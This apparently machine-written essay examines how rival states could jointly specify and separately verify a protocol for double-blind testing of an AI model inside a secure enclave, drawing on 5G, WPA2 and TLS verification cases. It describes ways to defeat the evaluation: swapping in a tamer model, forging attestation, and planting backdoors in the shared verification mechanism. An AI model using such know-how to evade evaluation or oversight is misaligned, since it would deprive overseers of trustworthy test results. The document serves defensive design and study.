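# Jointly Written and Separately Checked Formal Specifications Between Rival States

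## What rival governments would be specifying, and why

A formal specification describes a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that people can prove statements about the system and computers can check the proofs. Engineers have written formal specifications for many security protocols, including the one that protects web traffic. A protocol is a set of rules for who sends what to whom, in which order, and what each party checks before it continues. The engineers who write these specifications mostly want the same thing. Two governments that distrust each other would have different aims, but they may still need to run a protocol together, for example to test an AI model that one of them owns. They would have to agree on every line of the specification, and each would want to check the proofs with its own software and experts.

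No known treaty has a machine-checked annex of this kind. The evidence on whether one could work comes from protocol verification in computer science, inspection equipment that states have built together, and the texts of arms-control agreements.

Suppose State A owns an advanced AI model and keeps its weights secret. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. State B wants to know whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help design a biological weapon, and has written secret test questions to find out. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons for keeping the questions secret: a good test of weapons knowledge has to include some of that knowledge, and a state that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) makes the same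 case for private companies and their auditors, and finds that existing methods protect auditors' secrets less well than model owners' secrets.

The two states therefore run the test inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Each state enters its secret, and the enclave releases only an agreed result. Arms inspectors use a similar idea in information barriers, devices that measure a secret object and show only a red or green light.

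### The protocol in six steps

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for companies and outside testers. The steps below apply it to two hostile states.

The states first agree on the code. State A supplies the program that runs the model, and State B supplies the program that sends it the questions and scores the answers. B fears that A's program might copy the questions out to A, while A fears that B's program might write pieces of the weights into the result. Each could check the other's code by reading it, but the code may also be secret. Trask and colleagues address this with redaction. Each side blacks out the sensitive parts of its code, and a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

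Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about which code it is running. Both states fear that the machine is running something else. The processor computes a fingerprint (a hash) of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secrets inside the chip. Each state compares them with values it has computed independently, ideally by building the same software from public source code. It also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. According to Trask and colleagues, the operator of the computer and the manufacturer of the chip would have to collude to break the guarantee. That may reassure two companies, but a state in a dispute with the United States has reason to treat manufacturer and rival as one party, because the published trials used chips from Intel, AMD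 and Nvidia, which are all American.

State A then loads the weights over an encrypted channel, since anyone who stole them would have the model. State B's concern is that A could load a tamer model than the one it actually uses, and every later step would run correctly but on the wrong model. Attesting the software does not rule this out. Harack proposes a cryptographic commitment, a value that uniquely identifies a piece of data without revealing it. If A's hardware produced such a value when the model was first trained or used, B can later check that the weights in the enclave match.

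When State B loads the tests, it risks A learning the questions and training against them. A, in turn, cannot read B's questions, and some might be meant to find out what the model knows about A's armed forces rather than to test for anything related to biological weapons.

Neither state should be able to see inside the enclave during the run, but information can still escape through side channels, which are physical traces such as the time chips take to exchange data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, lists such leaks as an open problem for large clusters of processors. Only the party that launched the enclave can switch it off. If State A launched it, State B has to consider what happens when A stops a test that it expects to fail.

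Finally, the enclave releases the result to one state or both, shuts down and erases what it held. A will want the result small, because B could learn a great deal about the weights from thousands of free-form answers but learns very little from a single pass or fail. B wants enough detail for the result to be useful, but if A also receives detailed scores, it may learn which topics B asked about. B also needs to know that the result it receives came from the run it approved.

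### What a specification contains and what a proof establishes

A formal specification of this test has three parts. The protocol model defines who the participants are, what they send and what they check. The threat model defines what an attacker can read, change, forge or break into. The property list states what must be proved about the protocol and against which attacker. In the running example, each state is treated as an honest participant for one property and a possible attacker for another. State B's questions must stay secret from State A, which may own the building and has written half the code, and State A's weights must stay secret from State B.

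Write P for the protocol model and T for the threat model. Together they determine a set of traces, Tr(P, T), which are all the sequences of events that can occur when the honest participants follow P and the attacker does anything that T allows. A property φ is a condition that a trace either meets or violates. To prove φ is to show that

for every trace t in Tr(P, T), φ(t) holds.

The secrecy of B's questions, in a simple version, is the condition that no trace contains both of these events, for any question q:

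Load(B, q) and Knows(A, q).

A property that protects the result could require that whenever the event Release(r) occurs, the events Approve(A, c) and Approve(B, c) occurred earlier, and r is what the code c computes from the loaded weights and questions. There are usually infinitely many traces, because the protocol can run any number of times and the attacker can compose messages of any length. A million successful trial runs therefore cannot show that the property holds for every trace, which requires a mathematical proof. The proof covers only what the model represents, so if P contains no clock, a proof about P does not rule out timing leaks.

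When a property fails, the evidence is an attack trace, a sequence of steps that the model allows and that violates the property. Trask and colleagues have the enclave put the key for its encrypted channel into the attestation report. Suppose the two states forget this step. State A sets up an honest enclave and, next to it, a second machine with altered software. B sends its random number, and A passes it to the honest enclave, which returns a genuine, fresh report. A forwards that report to B with the second machine's encryption key. B checks every fingerprint, finds nothing wrong, and encrypts its secret questions with that key, which lets A read them.

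A protocol verifier, such as Tamarin or ProVerif, is a program that searches for a proof or an attack trace in a protocol model. The search is hard and may never end, because no algorithm can settle such questions for every protocol that may run an unlimited number of times. Checking a finished proof is much easier. A proof checker only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, and it can be small enough for a government to write its own. A rival state that accepts a verifier's answer relies on a large and intricate program, whereas it can run a finished proof through any checker it likes. An attack trace requires even less trust, because engineers on both sides can follow it by hand.

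### Three questions that the word "verified" runs together

Even after the test protocol has been verified, one open question is whether the specification is what both sides want. The property list might protect the questions perfectly but omit any protection against the substitution of a tamer model. B would then have agreed to a test that meets its specification but could be run on the wrong model. No program can detect this omission, because it has only the specification to check against, so people have to read the text and argue about it.

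Whether the proof holds is a separate, purely mathematical question. Two states can answer it with proof checkers and get the same result, even if they agree on nothing else.

The machine may also not match the specification. A correct design prevents the attack above by putting the channel key into the report. If the software in the actual data center leaves the key out, the attack still exposes B's questions, even though the proof about the design remains valid. Attestation, rebuilding software from source and physical inspection can help check for a mismatch, but none of them gives the certainty of a proof.

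The word "verification" is also ambiguous. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that it can mean either proving that a system has certain properties or checking that a state keeps an agreement. They judge formal methods for language models to be "severely underdeveloped". Specifying the test protocol is much less ambitious than what those methods attempt, because it treats the AI model as a block of secret numbers and requires no proof of how the model behaves.

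### The working demonstrations

Parts of the running example already exist. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic tested a model in an Nvidia H100 enclave, using OpenMined's software PySyft. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. Anthropic and the institute both reviewed and signed all the code before it ran. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, computing and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so nearly all the time went into writing and agreeing on the code. Harack cites the pilot as showing that mutual privacy is already possible, but this slightly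 overstates the result, because neither side had a secret at stake. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the central milestone of protecting real confidential assets on both sides.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that, in a second round, outside testers had examined a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The other tester, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts on harmful content. This is now the closest working case to the test of State A's model.

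Trask and colleagues state its limits openly. Some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the system, so the testers could not inspect everything, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not independently reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. The equivalent in the running example is State A owning the model, running the data center and vouching for the machine. These limits all concern whether the machine matches the design, so a better proof would not remove them. The participants in both pilots were partners who wanted the trial to succeed, and neither report contains a formal specification or a proof of the protocol. The pilots do establish that the six steps can run on existing hardware.

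It is less clear whether these methods can run for the largest models. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, before the Gemini trial, said they would need significant efficiency gains to be viable for frontier systems. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent and consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, but they ran a small model on a single processor and left clusters of many machines to future work.

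### Why rivals might write it together

Recent proposals for checking AI agreements between states tend to assume designs that both sides can examine. Harack's proposal relies on code that all parties have inspected "down to the byte" and can prove correct for its purpose. He thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because their designers did not set out to stop a determined great power. To protect state secrets, he proposes a neutral data center that both sides oversee jointly, and expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists formal specification and theorem proving among its research priorities for trustworthy audit tools. Neither work explains how two adversaries would agree on the code's purpose, which the property list is meant to define.

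Bucknall and colleagues come closest to asking whether such joint work is wise. They compare four areas of AI safety (verification mechanisms, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations) and ask whether cooperation in each could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They judge verification mechanisms and protocols to be better suited to cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations. By "protocols" they mean codified procedures and best practices, which is broader than the message-by-message rules of the running example. They reason that verification mostly confirms claims a state has already made, so it need not reveal or create much that is new. They add that joint development, starting as low in the technical stack as possible, would help both sides trust the outcome.

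The paper also identifies a danger that is important for a jointly written specification: a rival could slip a "verification backdoor" into the shared mechanism and use it to feign compliance later. As a defense, the paper suggests developing the mechanism in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw, which would give many people the chance to notice a backdoor. A proof would go further by ruling out every attack that the threat model covers, though a state could still try to plant a weakness in the threat model itself. The paper's ranking rests on its authors' judgment and on historical analogies, since no rivals have yet built such a mechanism for AI. By that ranking, the protocol in the running example falls in the easier area, while the secret test it carries falls in the harder one.

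### Where the United States and China stand

Most of this literature is written with these two rivals in mind, and their governments have so far talked about AI in general terms. Bucknall and colleagues recount a first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during a summit in Beijing in May 2026 that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. In September the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue",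 while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue".

Bessent came closer to discussing joint testing on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would still fall well short of running a test together. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

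Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. Bessent described an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side had explained by 28 November how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). As of early December 2026, neither government had published a technical text for testing the other's models.

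## Agreeing on the protocol model

Two states could agree on the six steps of the AI test in prose and still write different protocol models of them, because a model leaves out most of the real system and prose rarely specifies which parts may be omitted. A proof covers only what the model represents, so any omission can hide an attack.

Prose can also contradict itself for years without anyone correcting it. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025), a review of how engineers specify network protocols, gives an example from TCP, which carries much of the Internet's traffic. In the 1981 standard, a diagram and a worked example nine pages later disagree about the reply to one message. Programmers followed the example, and the official correction came in 1989. Standards bodies also leave some points vague on purpose to let companies differ, and diplomats do the same to reach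 agreement.

### What a model keeps and leaves out

The first step in writing a model is to choose the roles. In the running example, State A, State B and the enclave clearly each need their own role. The data center's operator and the service that checks attestation reports could be separate roles or parts of another. The choice matters because, in the model, two machines merged into one role share all their information and can never confuse each other's messages.

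The model represents messages as symbolic expressions instead of strings of bits. The expression encrypt(q, k) stands for the questions q encrypted with the key k, and only someone with the matching private key can recover q. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) describes this assumption of perfect cryptography as common to Tamarin and ProVerif. Both tools also allow an unlimited number of protocol runs, or sessions, and an attacker who controls the network. Such models usually leave out message length, although in reality A could use the length of B's encrypted file to estimate roughly how many questions it contains.

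A model also needs checks, which are the comparisons a participant makes before continuing, and stored state, which is what it remembers between messages or sessions. Stored state makes proofs much harder, so modelers are tempted to remove it. For example, a 5G phone and its carrier each keep a counter to recognize old messages. Several earlier analyses of mobile phone protocols replaced the counters with random numbers and omitted the procedure for resynchronizing them. Basin, Radomirović and colleagues (2018) say in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* that analyses simplified this way would have missed the attacks they found. Their model condenses 722 pages of standards into about 500 lines, which negotiators could read one by one.

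### Three steps of the test as rules

Tamarin describes a protocol as a set of rules. Each rule lists the facts it needs, the event it records and the facts it produces. In a simplified version of that notation, State B's check of the enclave and the loading of its questions look like this:

```
Rule 1: Challenge
  needs     !Approved(B, c), New(n)
  records   Challenge(B, n)
  produces  Send(n), Waiting(B, c, n)

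Rule 2: Report
  needs     !Running(E, c, k), Receive(n)
  records   Report(E, c, k, n)
  produces  Send(signed(fingerprint(c), k, n))

Rule 3: Load the questions
  needs     Waiting(B, c, n), !Questions(B, q),
            Receive(signed(fingerprint(c), k, n))
  records   Load(B, q)
  produces  Send(encrypt(q, k))
```

In rule 1, State B, which has approved the code c, draws a new random number n, sends it and remembers that it is waiting for an answer. In rule 2, an enclave E that runs c and has the public channel key k receives a number and replies with a signed report containing the code's fingerprint, the key and the number. Only a genuine chip can produce the expression signed(...). In rule 3, B receives a report that matches what it is waiting for, encrypts its questions with the key in the report and sends them. The recorded events do not affect the run, but the property list refers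 to them. For instance, the secrecy condition for B's questions refers to the event Load(B, q).

Small changes to these rules can change what the protocol allows. An exclamation mark means that a fact remains available after use. Waiting has none, so B accepts only one report per challenge. If it had one, B could send its questions again for each further matching report. A repeated letter means that the values must match. Because n appears in both Waiting and Receive, rule 3 applies only if the two numbers are equal. Deleting k from the signed report and letting B take the key from an ordinary message would allow the second-machine attack described earlier.

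The rules also include no clock, and if a report is lost, B waits forever. A real system would try again, so the states would need at least one more rule to settle whether B reuses n and whether the enclave keeps k. The WPA2 case below shows how much can depend on a rule for resending.

### Two models of 5G authentication

When a phone joins a 5G network, the 5G-AKA protocol lets the phone and the networks authenticate each other and agree on a secret key. The serving network runs the nearby antenna, and the home network is the carrier that issued the SIM card. The industry body 3GPP publishes the protocol in prose. Two academic teams turned that prose into Tamarin models at about the same time and found different attacks.

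Basin and colleagues treated the home network as one party because they judged that very few security properties depended on its internal structure. In *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA*, Cremers and Dehnel-Wild (2019) divided it into an authentication server and a store that holds subscribers' long-term keys, since the standard gives each its own role. They had also learned from a large telecommunications company that carriers' internal networks differ greatly from the links between carriers.

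| | Basin and colleagues | Cremers and Dehnel-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Version 15.1.0, June 2018 | Version 0.7.0, an earlier draft |
| Parties | Phone, serving network, home network | Phone, serving network, authentication server, key store |
| Protected channels | One, between the two networks | Two, the second of them inside the home network |
| What the channels guarantee | Secrecy, authenticity and no replay, but no link between a message and its session | The same |
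| Main attack from confused sessions | One customer pays for another's calls | An attacker impersonates another customer |
| Left out | The home network's internal messages | Counter resynchronization and most privacy questions |

In the impersonation attack, the attacker owns a SIM card from the victim's carrier, has extracted its secret key and has recorded the victim's encrypted identity off the air. The attacker opens two sessions at once, one with the recorded identity and one with the attacker's own card. The authentication server forwards both requests to the key store. The store's answers contain key material but no name or session number, so the server may attach the answer for the attacker's card to the victim's session. Both networks then associate the victim with a key the attacker can compute. A three-party model cannot show this attack because it treats the server and the store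 as one party and leaves out the messages between them.

Basin and colleagues found a similar confusion between the two networks. In the version they modeled, the home network sends the session key first and the subscriber's permanent identity later. If two sessions overlap, the serving network can pair a key with the wrong identity, and the wrong customer may get the bill. An edit in March 2018 introduced this flaw. Before then, the home network sent the identity with the first message. Basin and colleagues think the change was meant to protect privacy, since the home network now withholds the identity until the phone has shown that it is present. A reviewer who read only the edited passage would have had little reason to object.

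Both attacks depend on an assumption missing from the standard, that each message stays attached to its session. In the AI test, the enclave's report repeats B's number n to tie the report to its session. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild propose the same kind of repair, a fresh number that the answer must repeat, and prove that it stops the impersonation attack. They also show that a very similar repair, in which the phone chooses the number, fails because an attacker can use the same number in two sessions and cause the confusion again, so a model has to specify who chooses n.

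The comparison is not clean, because the two teams modeled different versions of the text and the billing gap did not yet exist in the earlier one. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild also note that their model and the other team's work both grew out of three-party models of a still earlier draft. Still, the choice of which parties to model was enough to make one team miss the impersonation attack. That team's model had its own strengths, since it included the resynchronization procedure and revealed a way to track a phone over time. In 2019 Cremers and Dehnel-Wild did not think it was feasible to analyze a single model that covered everything.

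### A WPA2 proof that missed an attack

WPA2 secures WiFi connections. A laptop and an access point agree on an encryption key by exchanging four messages, known as the handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) formally proves the protocol correct. According to its abstract, each part has its own proof, and the result holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without guessing a password, by exploiting the way it recovers from a lost message.

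When the laptop receives the third message, it installs the key and sets a counter to zero. It encrypts each packet with the key and the next counter value, which is safe only if no value is used twice with the same key. The laptop then confirms with the fourth message, which the attacker blocks. When no confirmation arrives, the access point sends the third message again, as the standard allows. The laptop reinstalls the same key and resets the counter. Its next packets reuse old values, which lets the attacker decrypt traffic.

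*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 model, each enough to hide this attack. The model treated each part of the protocol as a fixed sequence of messages, without the paths back to earlier steps that allow a reset. It left out the relevant properties of the encryption. Its only counter was for group messages, and it assumed this counter could only rise, although equipment that follows the standard can reset it. The 2005 proof therefore concerned a simpler protocol than the one routers use. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a commentary on the attack, says that researchers had formally analyzed the handshake "for some definition of the term".

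The first repairs were also inadequate. Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested a countermeasure, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. A year later, in *Release the Kraken* (2018), the two researchers showed ways around both, concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected, and recommended formal modeling of the standard.

Cremers and colleagues then built a much more detailed model. It includes resent messages, key renewal and a power-saving mode that later versions of the attack had exploited. It also departs from perfect cryptography by giving the attacker the key if the attacker obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and counter value. Without the repairs, the model shows the 2017 attack. With two repairs included, Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. Tamarin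 proved all but three of the analysis's roughly 70 statements without manual guidance. The analysis does not cover side channels or faults in particular products, and it neither proves nor rules out that a laptop could be made to reinstall a group key.

Rivals could copy two parts of this method. One is to remove a safeguard and see whether a known attack returns. State B could delete k from the signed report in rules 2 and 3 and run a verifier, which should then find the attack trace with the second machine. If it did not, the model would be too crude to support a proof that the attack is impossible.

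The other is to choose the more permissive reading where a text is unclear. The WiFi standard is unclear about whether a device keeps one queue of outgoing messages or several. Cremers and colleagues allowed several, because any attack on the stricter design would also appear in the looser one. Two states that cannot agree on a reading could likewise write a rule that allows both. This may produce false alarms (attacks that no real machine would permit) and gives the verifier more cases to search.

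### Three ways to write it jointly

The evidence on joint drafting comes from researchers and companies that wanted secure protocols, so we have to infer from how honest mistakes survived how well each method would catch a planted weakness.

If State A drafts the model and State B reviews it, B has a good chance of noticing a wrong key, a missing comparison or a rule that can never apply, but it is more likely to overlook something that A left out entirely. A hostile drafter could exploit this by merging two machines into one role, dropping the rule for lost messages or moving a field between messages, as 3GPP did with good intentions. B should therefore ask for a written reason for every simplification and rerun the verifier after every edit. Reviewing also saves B less work than it seems to, because B cannot tell what is missing from the model unless it has studied the prose standard as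 closely as A has. *It Takes a Village* reports that most of the effort in the 5G analysis by Basin and colleagues was spent understanding the standard, which took several person-months, while writing the model afterward was relatively quick.

If both states draft together, they have to settle an ambiguity before they can write the rule, which should expose many honest misunderstandings early. The closest precedent is TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic. It went through 28 drafts, and research teams verified models of drafts 18 and 21 while the text could still change. *It Takes a Village* also describes researchers who found a way to make large card payments without a PIN, then worked with a payment vendor on a new, formally verified component. In both cases the analysts and the designers shared a goal.

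A joint team can also develop shared blind spots. Once everyone has agreed to treat the data center as one party, nobody has much reason to model it as two. One side could also plant a weakness through a reasonable request, such as leaving out a counter because it makes the proof too slow. Counters often do make proofs too slow, so the other side could not treat the request as evidence of bad faith.

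The third method is for each state to model the same prose alone and then compare the results. Metere and Arnaboldi argue for analyzing several interpretations of a specification in *Automating Cryptographic Protocol Language Generation from Structured Specifications*. They cite a protocol that one group proved correct and another found vulnerable after formalizing it differently. Separate modeling offers the best protection against an omission by one side, whether accidental or deliberate, because the other side's model may include the missing part. It works less well if the teams think alike. Both 5G teams used Tamarin, and their models had a common ancestor. If the weakness is in the prose itself, both models may reproduce it, and the states then depend on their verifiers to find the attack.

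Two separately written models will differ in many ways that do not affect security. An attack trace can help find the differences that do. If the verifier finds an attack in only one model, the teams can follow the trace to the first step that the other model forbids, then look for the sentence in the prose specification that each team relied on. For 5G, this would have led them to ask whether a carrier's server can mix up two answers from its key store, which telecommunications engineers can investigate.

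Rivals also have a reason to hide what they find. A state that discovers an attack in its private model might save it for later and hand over a model in which the attack does not appear. The states could exchange cryptographic commitments to their models before revealing them, so that neither could change its model after seeing the other's, but a state could still commit to a weakened model. Separate modeling would then protect the other state only if its own experts found the attack.

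Of the three arrangements, separate modeling seems the best basis for an agreement between rivals. The states would first need to negotiate the prose together, then model it separately, and finally merge the two models rule by rule, recording why they left out each omitted detail. This is the most expensive arrangement because each side needs a team that understands the whole protocol.

### Specifications that can run

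Rules that a computer can execute give the two sides another way to find disagreements. In *Formal Methods for NC3 Systems*, Wick (2020) asks designers of nuclear command, control and communication systems to supply a description of the system's goals and an executable specification, which is a precise, machine-readable account of the protocol, such as a simple reference program. Ordinary testing covers only a small part of what could happen in these systems, because they run less often than commercial ones and may have to work when other networks have failed. A treaty test that the states ran only occasionally would have a similar problem.

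Besides proof, Wick gives three practical reasons to use executable text. It reduces misunderstandings caused by vague English or poor translation, which he considers especially dangerous in international systems. It can generate known-answer tests, which pair fixed inputs with the outputs a correct system should give. It also shows that someone can build the design.

In the running example, each state could write a small program from its own language version of the agreed prose. The states would then give both programs a report with the right fingerprint but an old random number. If one program sends the questions and the other refuses, the states have found a disagreement that a careful comparison of the two translations might have missed.

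Wick, a scientist at a company that develops verification tools, proposes the approach but describes no trial in a nuclear system. Work on QUIC, a newer Internet transport protocol, gives some evidence that the approach can expose errors. In *It Takes a Village*, researchers formally described parts of QUIC's message exchange, generated random messages that the description allowed and sent them to existing programs. They found numerous errors in the programs and several problems in the draft standard, including one that permitted a denial-of-service attack.

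Running a specification is a form of testing and cannot replace a proof. A laptop vulnerable to the WPA2 attack would pass any test in which each message arrived once and in order. The executable text and the proved model would also have to describe the same protocol. Metere and Arnaboldi's tool MetaCP tries to ensure this by generating both verifier input and a runnable C++ program from one structured description, although they demonstrate it only on small textbook protocols.

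### Drafts by language models

Language models could greatly reduce the work of producing several readings of one text. *It Takes a Village* calls the automatic translation of prose specifications into formal notation a major research opportunity. It also reports that Open Programmable Secure 5G, a program of the US military research agency DARPA, developed ways to turn standards documents into precise executable models. The program relied on the documents' regular structure and narrow subject matter. The review warns that the prose may contain gaps and errors, and that translation can introduce further errors.

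An invented rule should be fairly easy to catch if every rule has to cite the sentence it came from. A sensible guess that fills a gap would be harder to notice. Given the 5G standard, a language model might write a protocol model in which messages stay attached to their sessions, as most engineers would want. That protocol model would hide both session-confusion attacks, and the two states would not learn that their text had left the question open.

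Accuracy tests should therefore check whether a draft preserves known flaws in the prose, not just whether it loads into Tamarin, since a draft that leaves out a party can still load. The early 5G text and the unrepaired WPA2 standard contain suitable flaws, but the published analyses may have been in the language model's training data. Testers could avoid this problem by writing a new protocol, removing one check from the prose and counting how many drafts reproduce the resulting attack. A state would want this figure for documents like the treaty text before relying on machine-written drafts.

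Two language models trained on the same published examples may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between their drafts would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams. Disagreement would be useful even if neither system were very reliable. Before a negotiating session, each state could generate many formal models of the draft text and have its experts examine the clauses on which the models differ.

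## Agreeing on the threat model

Once the two states have merged their protocol models, they still have to agree on which attackers to consider. State B will want to list everything State A could do to a machine in A's own building, while State A will worry more about what B's inspectors could take away with them.

### The network attacker and what the states add to it

Most protocol analysis starts from the Dolev-Yao attacker, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in the early 1980s. This attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, redirect and replay any message, but cannot break the cryptography. Formally, the attacker has a set K of known messages, which starts with all public information and grows with every message that anyone sends. If x and k are in K, so is encrypt(x, k). If encrypt(x, k) and the private key for k are in K, so is x. Whenever an honest participant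 waits for a message, the attacker may deliver any member of K.

In Tamarin, the modeler writes extra capabilities as rules, in the same form as the protocol. Two additions for the AI test could look like this:

```
Rule 4: Forge a report
  needs     Receive(c, k, n)
  records   Forged(c, k, n)
  produces  Send(signed(fingerprint(c), k, n))

Rule 5: Open the machine
  needs     !PrivateKey(E, s)
  records   Opened(E)
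  produces  Send(s)
```

Rule 4 represents a chip maker that helps State A, or a thief who has stolen the signing key from a chip. A creates its own channel key k, waits for B's random number n, and forges a report containing k, n and the fingerprint of the approved code. The report passes B's check in rule 3, so B encrypts its questions with A's key. Rule 5 represents physical access. It sends the enclave's private key s over the network, which adds s to K and lets the attacker decrypt the questions. Modeling a dishonest participant requires a similar rule that publishes all of the participant's keys, so that the attacker can act in its name.

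The assumption of perfect cryptography is also part of the threat model, and it can be wrong in small ways. Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Seems Legit*, examined the usual symbolic model of a signature, which consists of one equation:

verify(sign(m, s), m, pk(s)) = true.

Under this equation, only one public key verifies a given signature. Some signature schemes, including the widely used RSA-PSS, let an attacker who has seen a signature create a new key pair whose public key also verifies it. These schemes still meet the standard definition of security, which only requires that nobody can forge a signature on a new message. Jackson and colleagues added equations for this and similar behavior to Tamarin and found new attacks on two protocols that earlier analyses had proved secure. In the AI test, such a scheme might let the owner of one machine pass off another machine's signed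 report as its own, so the states have to name the signature scheme and model what it really guarantees.

### One attacker made from two lists

The simplest way to combine the two threat models is to list every capability that either state names and prove each property against all of them together. The only exceptions are capabilities that would make a property meaningless, such as B publishing the questions that the property is meant to keep secret.

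Suppose T_A and T_B are the sets of attacker rules that the two states ask for, and T contains every rule in either set. Any sequence of events that can happen under T_A can also happen under T, because the attacker never has to use the extra rules. The same is true of T_B, so

Tr(P, T_A) ⊆ Tr(P, T) and Tr(P, T_B) ⊆ Tr(P, T).

A property that holds for every trace in the largest set also holds for every trace in the smaller sets it contains. If the list has n capabilities, there are 2ⁿ possible attackers, and a proof against the attacker with all n capabilities applies to all the others, so the states do not have to agree on which attackers are realistic.

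This argument works only if every addition gives the attacker more options. Tamarin also has restrictions, which discard traces, and Jackson and colleagues mention that modelers can use them to limit the attacker to passing on honest participants' messages. If State A's threat model includes such a restriction and the states copy both models into one file, the merged attacker is weaker than the one State B asked for. The merged model should keep all the attacker rules but only the restrictions that both states accept. New equations also need care, because an equation that makes two expressions equal can disable an honest rule that requires them to differ.

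The property must also be a statement about all traces. "The test can finish" is a statement about at least one trace, and a strong attacker can make it true even when the specification is wrong. If a drafting error prevents the honest enclave from ever sending an acceptable report, a forged report could still let the test finish. The states should therefore remove rules 4 and 5 when they check that the test can finish.

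### When no protocol is left

The combined attacker may be stronger than either state thinks plausible, and strong enough to defeat every available design. The table below varies only the machine's location. Every row assumes that the cryptography holds and that the attacker controls the network.

| Capabilities on the list | Machine in A's building | Machine in B's building | Machine at a shared site |
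|---|---|---|---|
| A can open a machine in its own building | A learns the questions | Both secrets safe | Both secrets safe |
| B can open a machine in its own building | Both secrets safe | B learns the weights | Both secrets safe |
| Both of the above | A learns the questions | B learns the weights | Both secrets safe |
| Both, and either state can plant a device at a shared site | A learns the questions | B learns the weights | Each can learn the other's secret |

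The first row lists State B's fears, which B can resolve by hosting the machine. The second lists State A's fears, and A would rather host the machine itself. Once the states combine their lists, only the shared site works, which is similar to the neutral data center that Harack proposes. No design works for the last row, because the enclave has to decrypt both secrets to run the test, and no sequence of messages can protect those secrets from someone who can read the machine's memory.

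The states could try to make the last capability on the list impossible, rather than just leaving it off, by guarding the shared site so closely that nobody can plant anything. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centers, can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not ready. They also call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A proof can assume that the guards succeed, but it cannot show that they do. Alternatively, the states could put less at risk. For example, B could bring only questions whose loss would do it little harm, though it would probably learn less about dangerous capabilities from a test made of those questions.

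The table would not apply to designs that avoid mutually trusted chips by computing on encrypted data, but those designs rely entirely on cryptography. If one state also insisted that its rival might be able to break any cryptography, the test would become mathematically impossible. When an attacker has unlimited computing power, two parties without a trusted machine cannot even find out whether their two private bits are both 1 without revealing anything else.

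### Naming an attack without revealing it

A list of the attacks a state fears is useful intelligence for its rival. If State B insists that the threat model include an attacker who can read the memory of one particular chip, State A may conclude that B has done this itself, or that B's own systems depend on that chip.

Events in the first week of December 2026 show how hard it is to act on such knowledge without revealing it. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Paoletto (2026) noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not identify the affected systems or describe the discoveries behind the warning. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI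 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods.

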